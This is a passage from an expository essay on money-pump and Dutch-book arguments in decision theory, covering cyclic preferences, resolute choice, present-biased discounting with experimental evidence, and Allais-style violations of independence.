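Gustafsson replies that Jones still prefers vanilla at $1 to chocolate, and that those are the only two results she can expect. He also has a pump that works on people who follow this rule. Suppose Jones has a ticket that gives her an equal chance of each flavor, and Mr. Whippee offers to leave her alone for 50 cents. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the flavor she got for the one she prefers to it, at a cost of $1. She will accept whichever flavor she drew. Refusing would therefore leave her with the same equal chance of each flavor but $1 poorer, so she pays the 50 cents. Her rule doesn't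 help her, because she would have ruled out both results at the start, when she could have kept the ticket for nothing.

### A pint of each

Dougherty has a different solution, in which Jones doesn't have to predict her own choices. She starts with three pints, one of each flavor. Mr. Whippee will offer her three trades, each of them whether or not she accepts the others: she can get a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and $1, a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate.

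Jones wonders whether to accept the first deal. She doesn't know what she will do about the other two, so she considers every possibility.

| Later deals she accepts | If she refuses the first deal | If she accepts the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, $1 poorer |
| Second only | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, $1 poorer |
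| Third only | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, $1 poorer |
| Neither | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, $1 poorer |

In every row, accepting the first deal replaces a pint of vanilla with a pint of strawberry and costs her a dollar. She prefers that, so she should accept no matter what she does later. The same reasoning applies to the second and third deals, so she accepts all three. She ends up with one pint of each flavor, as she had at the start, but with a dollar less.

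Dougherty notes two limits to his argument. It works only if Jones's preference between two flavors doesn't depend on what else is in her freezer. He imagines a woman named Smith whose preferences are cyclic when she has one pint but not when she has two or more. Smith seems just as irrational as Jones, and Dougherty regrets that his argument doesn't apply to her. The argument also doesn't apply to things people can have only one of at a time. Mr. S., for example, can't be an assistant, associate and full professor at once.

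The other limit is that her decisions must not influence each other. If refusing the first deal would make her refuse the others, and accepting it would make her accept them, she should compare accepting all the deals with refusing them all. She would then refuse. Dougherty thinks we can set this possibility aside if her preferences stay the same and she bases each choice only on them. But some philosophers think she should also consider her plans.

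### Sticking to a plan

When Jones reasons backward, she assumes that at the last offer she will take whatever she then prefers. Gustafsson calls the principle behind this assumption decision-tree separability. A decision tree is a diagram of every choice a person might face. Under the principle, whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the tree she can no longer reach, so what she planned or could have had earlier makes no difference.

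The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this principle. His resolute chooser considers all the outcomes she could reach, picks an acceptable one and follows the path to it. When Mr. Whippee asks for a dollar up front, a resolute Jones decides to keep her vanilla and her money. She refuses to pay, then turns down the chocolate and then the strawberry, although she would have taken the strawberry if it had been the only offer of the day.

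Resolute choice protects Jones from all the pumps so far, provided she has a plan to stick to. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person would find at least one option acceptable when choosing among all of them, and vicious if she would find none acceptable. If Jones's cycle is vicious, she has no acceptable plan to adopt. McClennen avoids this difficulty by assuming that some option is always acceptable.

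Gustafsson's reply focuses on the moment when Jones turns down the strawberry. If she still prefers it to vanilla, all things considered, she is choosing what she likes less. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because her preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about. A defender of resolute choice could answer that her plan saved her a dollar, but by this point Mr. Whippee can no longer take the dollar, and sticking to the plan only gets her vanilla when she could have strawberry.

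The two sides compare her vanilla with different things. It is better than what she would have had if she never kept to her plans, which is vanilla and a dollar less, but worse than what she could have now. McClennen needs a reason why the first comparison should still matter to her. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, reads him as treating the plan as a reasonable compromise between her earlier and later selves that benefits all of them.

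Perhaps making the plan changes what Jones prefers, so that by the third offer she would rather have vanilla. Rabinowicz earlier read McClennen this way. But as Gustafsson points out, she then escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences, so her escape doesn't show that they are rational. Or perhaps making the plan leaves her unable to accept, as Ulysses was unable to leave the mast. In that case, she has an option that wasn't part of the original problem, and a trader could attach a high enough cost to it that it wouldn't be worth taking.

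Finally, Jones might care about sticking to her plans. She might prefer keeping vanilla to getting strawberry by breaking a plan, even though she otherwise prefers strawberry to vanilla. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply. He gives the same answer if Jones just hates being pumped, because once she can no longer keep her vanilla for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does next.

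I think this is the weakest part of his reply. He acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal theory, on which people may care about whatever they like. Broome made the same departure when he asked whether Herb had a good reason to treat two purchases of Fiat stock as different outcomes. The money pump was appealing because it would show Jones failing by her own standards, without anyone else judging what she ought to care about.

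Rabinowicz takes a position in between. He thinks a resolute person still faces the same problem, because she meets each offer as it comes and could depart from her plan. But he sees resoluteness as a kind of self-control that people have to different degrees, not as a requirement of rationality. If Jones can count on herself to refuse the strawberry, she can plan to keep her vanilla. If she knows she will give in, she should take that into account and pay the dollar. On this view, two people with the same cyclic preferences can both be rational even though only one of them loses money.

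### Whether the loss proves anything

Even if a trader can pump Jones when she sees every trade coming, concluding that her preferences are irrational takes a further step. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes this step as judging attitudes by the choices they lead to, as one might know a corrupt tree by its fruit.

Rabinowicz thinks we should also ask whether an attitude is well founded. In his example, a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her tomorrow. If that happens, she will be only 50% confident of some claim, although her evidence will still support 75%. A bookmaker sells her two tickets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if nobody brainwashes her.

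Both prices are fair by her present estimates. If nobody brainwashes her, she gets the refund and loses $1 on the first ticket. If someone does brainwash her, she makes $4 on the first ticket, but she now thinks the second is worth only $10 and sells it back at that price, losing $5. Either way, she is $1 poorer. If each bet comes with a small bonus and the final offer comes whatever she does today, the scheme works even when she knows about it. But it would be odd to call her irrational for distrusting her brainwashed self.

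Rabinowicz admits that Jones is different, because she doesn't expect her judgment to get worse, so he offers another comparison. A wife prefers strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate, and her husband prefers chocolate to strawberry. They share a freezer and a bank account, and neither consults the other. A trader sells the wife strawberry for their vanilla and some money. On the same terms, he then sells the husband chocolate for the strawberry, and the wife vanilla for the chocolate. The couple have paid three times to end up where they started, though neither has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational choice. Rabinowicz thinks a person at different times is like this couple. It would be good for them to coordinate, but neither is irrational if they don't.

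*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* concludes that money pumps support only conditional advice. A trader can exploit people with cyclic preferences only if they make their decisions one at a time, so people who intend to decide that way should avoid such preferences. This is good advice for most people, since it is hard to decide everything in advance. But the reasons for it are convenience and self-control, which leave open whether anything is wrong with the preferences themselves.

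Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, goes further and holds that what a person ought to do depends only on her state of mind at that moment, and that her only options are the decisions she can make right then. He considers someone who is invited to write an article and believes she would keep putting it off. It would be best to accept and then write it, but she can't get it written by deciding now. On his view she should therefore decline, though we might criticize her for having so little control over her future self.

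Hedden calls a series of actions tragic if the person would prefer some other series the whole time. When Jones has a pint of each, accepting all of Mr. Whippee's deals is tragic for her. But she makes three separate decisions, each right at the time, and never decides on the series as a whole. On Hedden's view there is nothing else to assess, so her loss over time is unfortunate but isn't evidence of irrationality.

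Hedden's objection is less obviously effective when Jones pays at the first step, because she loses her money in a single decision. He could still say that she didn't have the option of keeping her vanilla for free, since she would have had to refuse later trades and couldn't decide in advance to do so. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational for her at that point, but he criticizes the preferences that leave her with nothing better to choose. She has those preferences at every moment, including the first.

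So Hedden and Gustafsson disagree about whether we can fault Jones's present preferences for what they will lead her to do later. A serious drawback of Hedden's view is that it implies no series of decisions is ever irrational as a series, however badly it turns out. Gustafsson's view also has a drawback, because he has to assume that a rational person would never knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free, even when she knows that she wouldn't in fact have kept it.

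### Taking away the trader

One way around this dispute is to argue that cyclic preferences are flawed even without any trades. According to Levy, Gustafsson himself took this view in 2013, arguing that the trader is only there for dramatic effect and that objections about foresight and planning are therefore irrelevant. If Jones could take any one of the three flavors, with no trades before or after, she would still prefer another whichever she took, like Mr. S. The money pump just makes this flaw easier to see, much as Lewis thought a Dutch book exposes contradictory opinions.

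Levy's objection about Mr. S. applies here too, since someone's preferences between pairs of options don't determine what they want when all the options are available. His example is Maurice, who can happily go to Rome when he could also stay home or go mountaineering, because he thinks of Rome as cultured and not cowardly. In Rabinowicz's terms, Maurice's cycle is benign, and the supposed flaw appears only if a cycle is vicious.

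This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the pump as a dramatization of an underlying inconsistency. If the cycle is benign, there may be no inconsistency, so we need the trades to show that something is wrong. If the cycle is vicious, the person already has a problem, and the trades add little. Gustafsson returned to trades in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where the pumps work on both kinds of cycle because each choice is between only two results.

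### Losing money by wanting more of it

The argument might also prove too much. Suppose a woman's only relevant preference is for more money over less. A trader makes her infinitely many offers of $1, each in half the time of the one before, so that he can finish within two minutes. She can stop whenever she likes and keep what she has. But if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay a $10 penalty.

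At every offer, she would be better off with one more dollar, but if she accepts them all, she loses $10. Hedden discusses a similar puzzle, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and sends the eater to Hell only if she eats infinitely many of them. One more slice never makes the difference. If accepting every offer in a case like this shows that a person's preferences are irrational, then it is irrational to want more money.

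Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If it did, she could predict at the first offer that she would accept all the others and lose $10, so she ought to refuse it. He also argues, using a more cautious form of backward induction, that rationality can't even permit her to accept them all. Unlike Jones, who has to pay Mr. Whippee, she doesn't have to pay anyone.

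It is much less clear what she should do, because wherever she stops, she could have had another dollar. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should take nothing. If she planned to stop at the fiftieth dollar, for example, she would have no good reason to stop when she got there, since nothing is special about that one. He therefore has to accept that turning down free money, unlike paying for what you could have kept, is not a sign of irrationality.

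That distinction seems reasonable, and he needs it because he can't dismiss endless offers as unrealistic. He thinks a preference is irrational if it would force someone into an irrational choice in any possible situation. The distinction also requires showing that the trader can take something from Jones and give her nothing for it, not just that cyclic preferences leave her with less than she could have had.

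The table lists the main replies open to Jones and her defenders, with the pumps each one stops and what it costs them.

| Reply | Pumps it stops | Pumps it doesn't stop | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay for a preference | All of them | None | Flavor must matter less to her than anything the trader could charge |
| Look ahead | The ordinary pump | Repeated offers, paying first, a pint of each | She has to predict her own later choices |
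| Look ahead, but expect one mistake to lead to others | The ordinary pump, repeated offers | Paying first, a pint of each | She can't trust her own judgment after a slip |
| Avoid results she would have ruled out at the start | Paying first | The version with a ticket for a random flavor | She ends up with chocolate when she would rather have paid for vanilla |
| Let her taste in flavors depend on what else she owns | A pint of each | The other pumps, if her preferences about single pints are still cyclic | Her preferences have to change with the contents of her freezer |
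| Stick to a plan | All of them, if she finds some result acceptable | All of them, if she doesn't | She turns down what she prefers, or has to care about plans for their own sake |
| Judge people only at a single moment | None, but her losses over time prove nothing | All of them | No series of decisions is ever irrational as a series |
| Ask whether her preferences are well founded | None, but her losses don't settle the matter | All of them | Someone has to show that a cycle can be well founded |
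| Point to endless offers | None, but turning down a sure gain no longer proves irrationality | All of them | It doesn't help her if paying for what she could have kept is still irrational |

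## Preferences that change with time

Jones's tastes stayed the same from Mr. Whippee's first offer to his last. Other people's preferences are consistently ordered at any one moment, but the order changes as a date gets closer. Suppose Nora would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because one more day is a short wait for $10. But she would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. If she still has that second preference on day 30, she will want the $100 after all, though she has learned nothing new.

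### A constant rate of impatience

Economists describe impatience as discounting, or giving a benefit less weight the further off it is. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked which ways of discounting allow a person to carry out her plans.

He distinguished two reasons for caring about a date. He might put a high value on champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, or a low value because September is a long way off. The birthday matters as much in January as in August, but the distance shrinks every day, so discounting by distance can make him abandon a plan.

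Write λ(n) for the weight someone gives to a benefit n days away, and suppose this weight depends only on the delay. On day 0, Nora compares days 30 and 31 using λ(30) and λ(31). When day 30 comes, she compares the same two days using λ(0) and λ(1). She can be sure of sticking to her plan, whatever the payments are, only if

λ(31)/λ(30) = λ(1)/λ(0)

The same has to hold for every other pair of neighboring days, so each extra day must reduce the weight by the same factor, k. If λ(0) is 1, then λ(n) must be kⁿ, which is exponential discounting. Strotz proved this for someone spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. He explained that a person with a constant discount rate would divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 the same way whether she decided in 1956 or in 1957.

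A woman who discounts at a constant rate can still be very impatient. If k = 0.9, she would value $100 in 30 days at $4.24 today, and $110 in 31 days at $4.20. She would take the $100 in both of Nora's choices and never change her mind.

Nora's own pattern is diminishing impatience, which Cheung (2024) describes as being more impatient about the near future than about the far future. The most common model of it in behavioral economics, which David Laibson proposed in 1997, is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It keeps a constant rate, δ, and adds one extra discount, β, on everything that isn't immediate:

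U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's utility, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. This is exponential discounting if β is 1, and the person has present bias if β is less than 1. Suppose Nora's β is 0.8, her δ is 1, and each extra dollar gives her the same utility before discounting.

| When she chooses | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
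| Day 0 | $80 | $88 | To wait for the $110 |
| Day 30 | $100 | $88 | The $100 |

On day 0, β reduces both payments by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which she prefers. On day 30, it reduces only the $110. Any β below 100/110, or about 0.91, would make her switch.

### Selling the wait and buying it back

Suppose Nora has a voucher for $100 on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to replace it with a voucher for $110 on day 31, for a fee of $5. She values the new voucher at $88 and the old one at $80, so she pays. On day 30, he offers her $100 in cash for the new voucher, again for $5. She still values the voucher at $88, which is less than the $95 she would have after the fee, so she pays again. She ends up with the same $100 on day 30 that she would have had without the trader, minus the $10 she paid him.

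He can't do to her what the department head did to Mr. S., because she now has cash and no voucher to swap. He has to wait until someone owes her money again. But she can harm herself in much the same way without a trader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, each time the chance comes, prefers one more small indulgence first.

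All this assumes Nora is naive. If she is sophisticated, she knows on day 0 that she would sell the new voucher back. The first swap would cost her $5 now and leave her with $95 on day 30, a combination she values at $71, so she keeps her $100 voucher. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will follow. It saves her the fees, but she doesn't get the $110 she would like to wait for.

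Strotz's other strategy is precommitment. Nora would pay $5 for the $110 voucher if the trader promised never to buy it back. Strotz chose to have his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He saw nothing irrational in paying to bind oneself, and thought people would do it more often if they were less unsure of what they would later want and what opportunities they would have.

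But a trader can take advantage of a sophisticated person too. Suppose Nora already has the $110 voucher. The trader tells her he will offer her $95 in cash for it on day 30 unless she pays him $8 today. If he makes the offer, she will take the cash, which is worth $76 to her on day 0. If she pays him, she keeps the voucher, which is worth $88 to her on day 0, or $80 after the payment. So she pays $8 to keep a voucher she already owned, as Jones paid for her own vanilla. A resolute Nora would keep the $8 and turn down the cash.

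Unlike Jones, who had all her preferences from the start, Nora never has both of hers at once. On day 0 she wants to wait, and on day 30 she doesn't.

### What a constant rate doesn't prevent

Strotz's result helped turn exponential discounting from a convenient formula into a standard of rationality. According to Callender's *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), the threat of exploitation put exponential discounting "on a normative pedestal".

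The protection is narrower than it seems. Suppose the woman who discounts by 10% a day has the voucher for $100 on day 30. On day 0 a trader buys it from her for $5, since she values it at $4.24. On day 29 he sells it back to her for $89, since she now values it at $90. She ends up with the same voucher and $84 less, while Nora lost only $10.

Unlike Nora, who paid both times and had no use of anything in between, this woman had the use of $5 for 29 days. In effect she took out a loan at a terrible rate of interest, but by her own constant standard it was a good deal, because on day 0 the $89 seemed worth only $4.19 to her. So a constant discount rate keeps people from paying for nothing, but not from paying far too much.

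Some philosophers would say that this woman is irrational too. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, argues for zero discounting as the standard, the view that a benefit shouldn't count for less just because it comes later. Zero discounting passes Strotz's test because its rate is constant (k = 1), but every other constant value of k passes too.

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational. He builds what he considers the best case for exponential discounting, using a dominance argument and an assumption that discounting shouldn't be arbitrary, but rejects it as deeply flawed.

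One reason to take this seriously comes from Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They argue that a person who is properly forward-looking cares about her overall well-being on each future day, and not only about that day's pleasures. Such a person is bound to be time inconsistent. For example, suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to her well-being tomorrow, 0.16 to her well-being the day after, and so on at a constant rate. A pleasure two days away counts directly, with a weight of 0.16. It also counts through tomorrow's well-being, because tomorrow she will be looking forward to it, and this adds 0.4 × 0.4, or another 0.16. When we add up all such effects, pleasures today, tomorrow and on the next two days have weights of

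1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256

These are the weights in Laibson's formula with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. She discounts her well-being at a constant rate but still has present bias about her pleasures. If Nora's preferences came about like this, it would be odd to call them a simple failure of self-control, though the trader could still take her $10.

### How strong present bias is

Most early experiments asked people to choose between payments on different dates, as in Nora's case. This is a poor test because people don't have to spend money on the day they get it, and someone who can borrow has little reason to take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Participants may also doubt that the experimenter will pay them next month.

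Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by having people schedule tedious work. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks. The tasks were transcribing a line of blurry Greek letters and clearing four rows in the game Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, the subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, when the first batch of work was due, they divided them again. Depending on the decision, each task done in week 2 saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. A computer then randomly picked one of the decisions from the two weeks, and they had to carry it out. Everyone who finished got $100 in week 7, so putting off work didn't delay their pay.

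In week 1, the 80 subjects in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came, they assigned 24.12, or 9% fewer. The same people also divided sums of money between dates, with immediate payments in cash. The last column of the table uses each estimate of β to show how much Nora would have to get tomorrow to give up $100 today, ignoring δ.

| What people divided up | Estimated β | Break-even payment tomorrow |
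|---|---|---|
| Money, all delays | 0.974 | $102.67 |
| Money, three-week delays only | 0.988 | $101.21 |
| Work | 0.888 | $112.61 |

So the average subject wouldn't take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, unless she was as impatient about money as about work. By individual estimates, 56% of subjects were present-biased about work, but 29% had the opposite bias and took on more work when the day came. Subjects with strong present bias about work were no more likely than others to have it about money.

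In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let the subjects bind themselves by raising from 10% to 90% the chance that their earlier decision would count. When this was free, 59% chose it. These people had put off an average of 3.58 tasks in week 2, compared with 0.89 for the others, which suggests that many of them knew they tended to put off work. When it cost 25 cents, 91% declined. This is weak evidence against sophistication, because the average subject was putting off only about two minutes of work.

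The experiment may understate present bias. Each decision in week 2 had only a 9% chance of being the one that counted, so using the slider to choose less work for that day probably wouldn't change how much work a participant had to do. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect.

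*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all based on experiments in which people divided a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, depending mostly on whether the reward was money. Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias. Correcting for this reporting bias reduced the difference between money and other rewards, so the gap in the Berkeley results may not be typical.

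Experiments by the economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors rule out present bias as the only reason people depart from their plans. The results fit the idea that people are too optimistic. Someone who wrongly expects to keep to her schedule would see no point in paying for a way to enforce it, which may be another reason so few people do.

### Tastes that mature and ideals that fade

On day 29 Nora wants to wait, and once both dates have passed she will presumably wish she had. The chess player likewise held the same view of her game before and after it. Because Nora favors waiting on every day except day 30, it seems natural to call her choice that day a weakness.

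Other changes last. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. They distinguish between changes that come from learning something and fundamental changes, in which a person's desires change without new information about what they desire. The accountant may have learned that fires are dangerous, or he may simply have come to like accounting.

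Suppose a man pays $200 at age 20 for a tattoo of his favorite band, and $800 at 40 to have it removed. Like Nora, he has paid twice to end up where he started, but he got a tattoo he liked for years. If at 20 he would have said he'd probably want a bare arm by 40, his two selves agree and his plans never changed. If he would have said he wanted the tattoo forever, they disagree, but the later wish isn't a lapse.

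The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a harder case. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that she should think of the man who asks as someone else.

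Like Ulysses, the young nobleman binds his later self. But Ulysses would be grateful once he was out of earshot of the Sirens, while the older nobleman may spend the rest of his life believing that a foolish boy gave away his property. His wife can't settle the matter by asking what he wants, because his answer changes as he ages.

We can ask the same about the money pump, which is supposed to show that someone loses by her own standards. When Nora pays $5 to swap and another $5 to swap back, she loses by her standards on both days. On day 0 she would rather have kept her first voucher than gone through both swaps, and on day 30 she would rather still have the $10. Suppose instead that the trader charges no fees and she takes $100 on day 30 in place of $110 on day 31. By her day 0 valuation she has lost $8, but by her day 30 valuation she has gained $12. An accountant would record a $10 loss,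 implicitly siding with the earlier self.

The nobleman's case is similar. If he had not involved his wife, he might have paid a lawyer 1,000 rubles to draw up the gift and, after losing his ideals, another 1,000 to cancel it. Both the young socialist and the older landowner would rather have kept the land without paying the lawyer. They are like Rabinowicz's husband and wife with their shared freezer. But if the nobleman's wife keeps her promise, he doesn't end up back where he started. The younger man gets what he wanted and the older man doesn't, and the money-pump argument doesn't settle which of them should.

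Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared her to a family in which the oldest brother controls the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. If each brother has his own favorites, there may be no answer to what the family wants. Strotz doubted that the ethical questions could be answered, but as a practical rule he suggested trusting people to choose between future dates as long as none is close.

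The rule works well for Nora. Under it, we trust her preference on day 0, when both payments are a month away, too far off to tempt her. The rule would also support the young nobleman, since his inheritance is years away, but with less reason, because distance doesn't make him impartial between his own ideals and those of the man he will become.

### Putting dates into the utility function

Nora could object that the case against her assumes that utility doesn't depend on the date. People can want different things at different times, like the man who wears a green shirt on weekends. If utility can depend on the date, perhaps a single consistent function could describe all her choices, and the Dutch book would show only that her critics had assumed a simpler one.

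This objection works if the date in question is when she gets the money. Suppose Nora's rent is due today and she is $100 short, with a $20 penalty for paying late. She doesn't expect this to happen again. She can then prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, and $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, because the four payments are four different outcomes, and one function can give each its own value:

u($100, day 0) > u($110, day 1)

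u($110, day 31) > u($100, day 30)

On day 30 she has no rent to worry about, so she turns down the trader's second offer and waits for her $110. Noor (2009) suggests that some of the impatience in experiments comes from people in her position, since those who most need money are the most likely to sign up. He calculates that even extreme impatience could come from people who don't discount at all but expect to be slightly better off later.

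Nora's two answers on day 0 violate stationarity, which requires that adding the same delay to both options leaves their ranking unchanged. But they don't prove that she will change her mind. To predict a reversal, we also have to assume that she will answer the same way a month from now, when day 30 is "today". In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) calls this assumption time invariance. Schwarz's blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives an example in which someone's preferences about wine violate stationarity, although she and her future self agree about whether she should have wine on day 10. Millner (2018) points out that people can be time consistent without being time invariant.

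In Halevy's experiments, at least half of the subjects were time consistent, but a quarter of these violated stationarity. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so present bias couldn't explain why they changed their minds. An experimenter who asked all the questions on one day would have misjudged the subjects who were time consistent or had stationary preferences, but not both.

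The objection doesn't work for the Nora who paid the trader twice. On day 0 she ranks $110 on day 31 above $100 on day 30, and on day 30 she ranks the same two payments the other way around. No function of the amount and the date of payment can do both. She has to add a second date, the one on which she is choosing:

U(amount, payment date, choice date) = the amount if the two dates are the same, and 0.8 times the amount if payment comes later

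This single function fits everything she does, but it doesn't save her any money. It also gives the same voucher different values on day 0 and day 30, which is what her critics were complaining about.

Nora might also claim to prefer the whole history in which she pays to swap, pays to swap back and ends up $10 poorer. As with the twitching robot, we could write a utility function that ranks this history first, but Nora doesn't rank it first on any day. On day 0 she values the round trip at $71 and doing nothing at $80, and on day 30 she would like her $10 back. So she can't honestly say she wanted the whole month, as the girl who paid her father to chase her could say about her afternoon.

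So the Dutch book doesn't depend on leaving dates out of the utility function. If we include the payment date, the rent payer is safe, but the other Nora still loses $10 that she would rather have kept, whichever day we ask her. Her choice on each day was right by that day's preferences, so we can call the loss her error only if we assume that Nora on day 0 and Nora on day 30 are one agent who ought to have a single ranking. That is easy to accept for Nora, whose preferences are the same on every day but one. It is much harder to accept for the nobleman, who may hold one view for half his life and the opposite view for the other half.

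## Fairness, regret and what might have happened

Nora changes her mind because a date arrives, while other people change theirs because a coin lands or a job offer falls through. They had already planned for these outcomes, and a trader can charge them for the change as he charged Nora. But their preferences come from a concern for fairness or a liking for certainty, and most people have some of both.

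### One treat and two children

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright, because the toss is fairer.

No utilities fit this preference. The expected utility of the toss is ½u(Abby gets it) + ½u(Ben gets it), and the average of two numbers can't be higher than both of them.

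The preference also violates independence. Suppose that without a coin she would give the treat to Ben. Giving it to Ben is equivalent to tossing a coin and giving it to him whether it lands heads or tails. In the actual toss, Abby gets the treat on heads and Ben gets it on tails. The two options differ only on heads, where she prefers that Ben get it, so by independence she can't prefer the actual toss. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue against utilitarianism.

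Suppose the mother tosses the coin and Abby wins. She can now give Abby the treat or toss again, and she has always said she prefers a toss to giving it to Abby. In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), Ben points this out, and his mother answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance." Most parents would say the same. But if her preferences were only about who gets the treat and with what probability, Ben would be right that she should toss again, and the same argument would apply after every toss. A trader who charged her a penny a toss could then take all her money before she gave the treat to either child.

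### Eighty red balls

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence. The usual version has prizes of millions of dollars, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has one with smaller sums. Someone will draw a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. There are four tickets:

| Ticket | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
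| B | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because they will probably get nothing either way and D has the bigger prize. Let Ellen be one of them. If she maximized expected utility, her two preferences would imply, once we cancel what each pair has in common:

A over B: 0.20u(£1,000) > 0.19u(£1,200) + 0.01u(£0)

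D over C: 0.20u(£1,000) < 0.19u(£1,200) + 0.01u(£0)

They can't both be true, whatever the utilities are. So we can't explain her choices by saying that an extra £200 means less to her once she has £1,000, as economists usually explain caution about money. The table shows that she breaks independence. Within each pair, the tickets pay the same on red, and if we cover the red column, A looks just like C and B just like D. By independence, the red column shouldn't affect her choice, but it matters to Ellen because it determines whether £1,000 is certain.

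### Charging Ellen for a change of plan

Suppose Ellen has ticket C. Someone will draw the ball and first announce only whether it is red. Once she knows it isn't, C is worth £1,000 for certain, while D is a 95% chance of £1,200. Suppose she would then prefer the £1,000. A trader offers her D before the draw for £1, and will offer C back after the announcement for another £1. She can do the following:

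- Keep C. She gets nothing if the ball is red and £1,000 if it isn't.
- Pay £1 for D.
  - If the ball is red, she is £1 down.
  - If the ball isn't red, the trader offers her C again.
    - If she refuses, she has a 95% chance of being £1,199 up and a 5% chance of being £1 down.
    - If she accepts, she is £998 up.

If she considers each offer on its own, she pays for D because she prefers it to C, and then pays to swap back if the ball isn't red. Compared with keeping C, she ends up £1 worse off if the ball is red and £2 worse off if it is any other color.

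Ellen might instead still gamble on the £1,200 after hearing that the ball isn't red. Then the trader gives her B and uses the other pair. She pays £1 for A before the draw, because she likes certainty, and another £1 to return to B if the ball isn't red. After that announcement, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D, so whatever she would choose, she abandons one of her plans.

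*The Allais Paradox* asks people about the later choice directly, so the trader doesn't have to guess it. They choose first between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and then between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. The second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of getting to make the first. Someone who takes the certain $24,000 in the first and the 33% chance in the second has therefore shown the trader that she will switch once she learns she gets to choose.

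### Putting the toss into the outcome

The mother could reply that "Abby gets the treat" leaves out what she cares about. If we distinguish "Abby gets it after a fair toss" from "Abby gets it because I chose her", we can give both fair outcomes a utility of 1 and both unfair ones a utility of 0. The toss then has the highest expected utility.

This also answers Ben's argument for a second toss. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that if the mother tosses again when Abby wins the first toss, Ben's overall chance is three quarters and Abby's is one quarter. A second toss would therefore spoil the fairness of the first. Another answer they find plausible is that the treat belongs to Abby once she has won it.

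We can describe Ellen's outcomes more finely too. Getting nothing with ticket B might be much worse than getting nothing with ticket D, because with B she gave up a certain £1,000. If the disappointment is as bad for her as losing £3,000, and she otherwise values every pound equally, B is worth £998 to her and A is worth £1,000. D is still worth £228 and C £200, so both her choices maximize expected utility.

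Schwarz objects in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that disliking risk is different from fearing disappointment. Ellen might make the same choices on her deathbed, with the money going to children who will never hear about the draw. He suggests including "ran an avoidable risk" in the outcome instead of disappointment.

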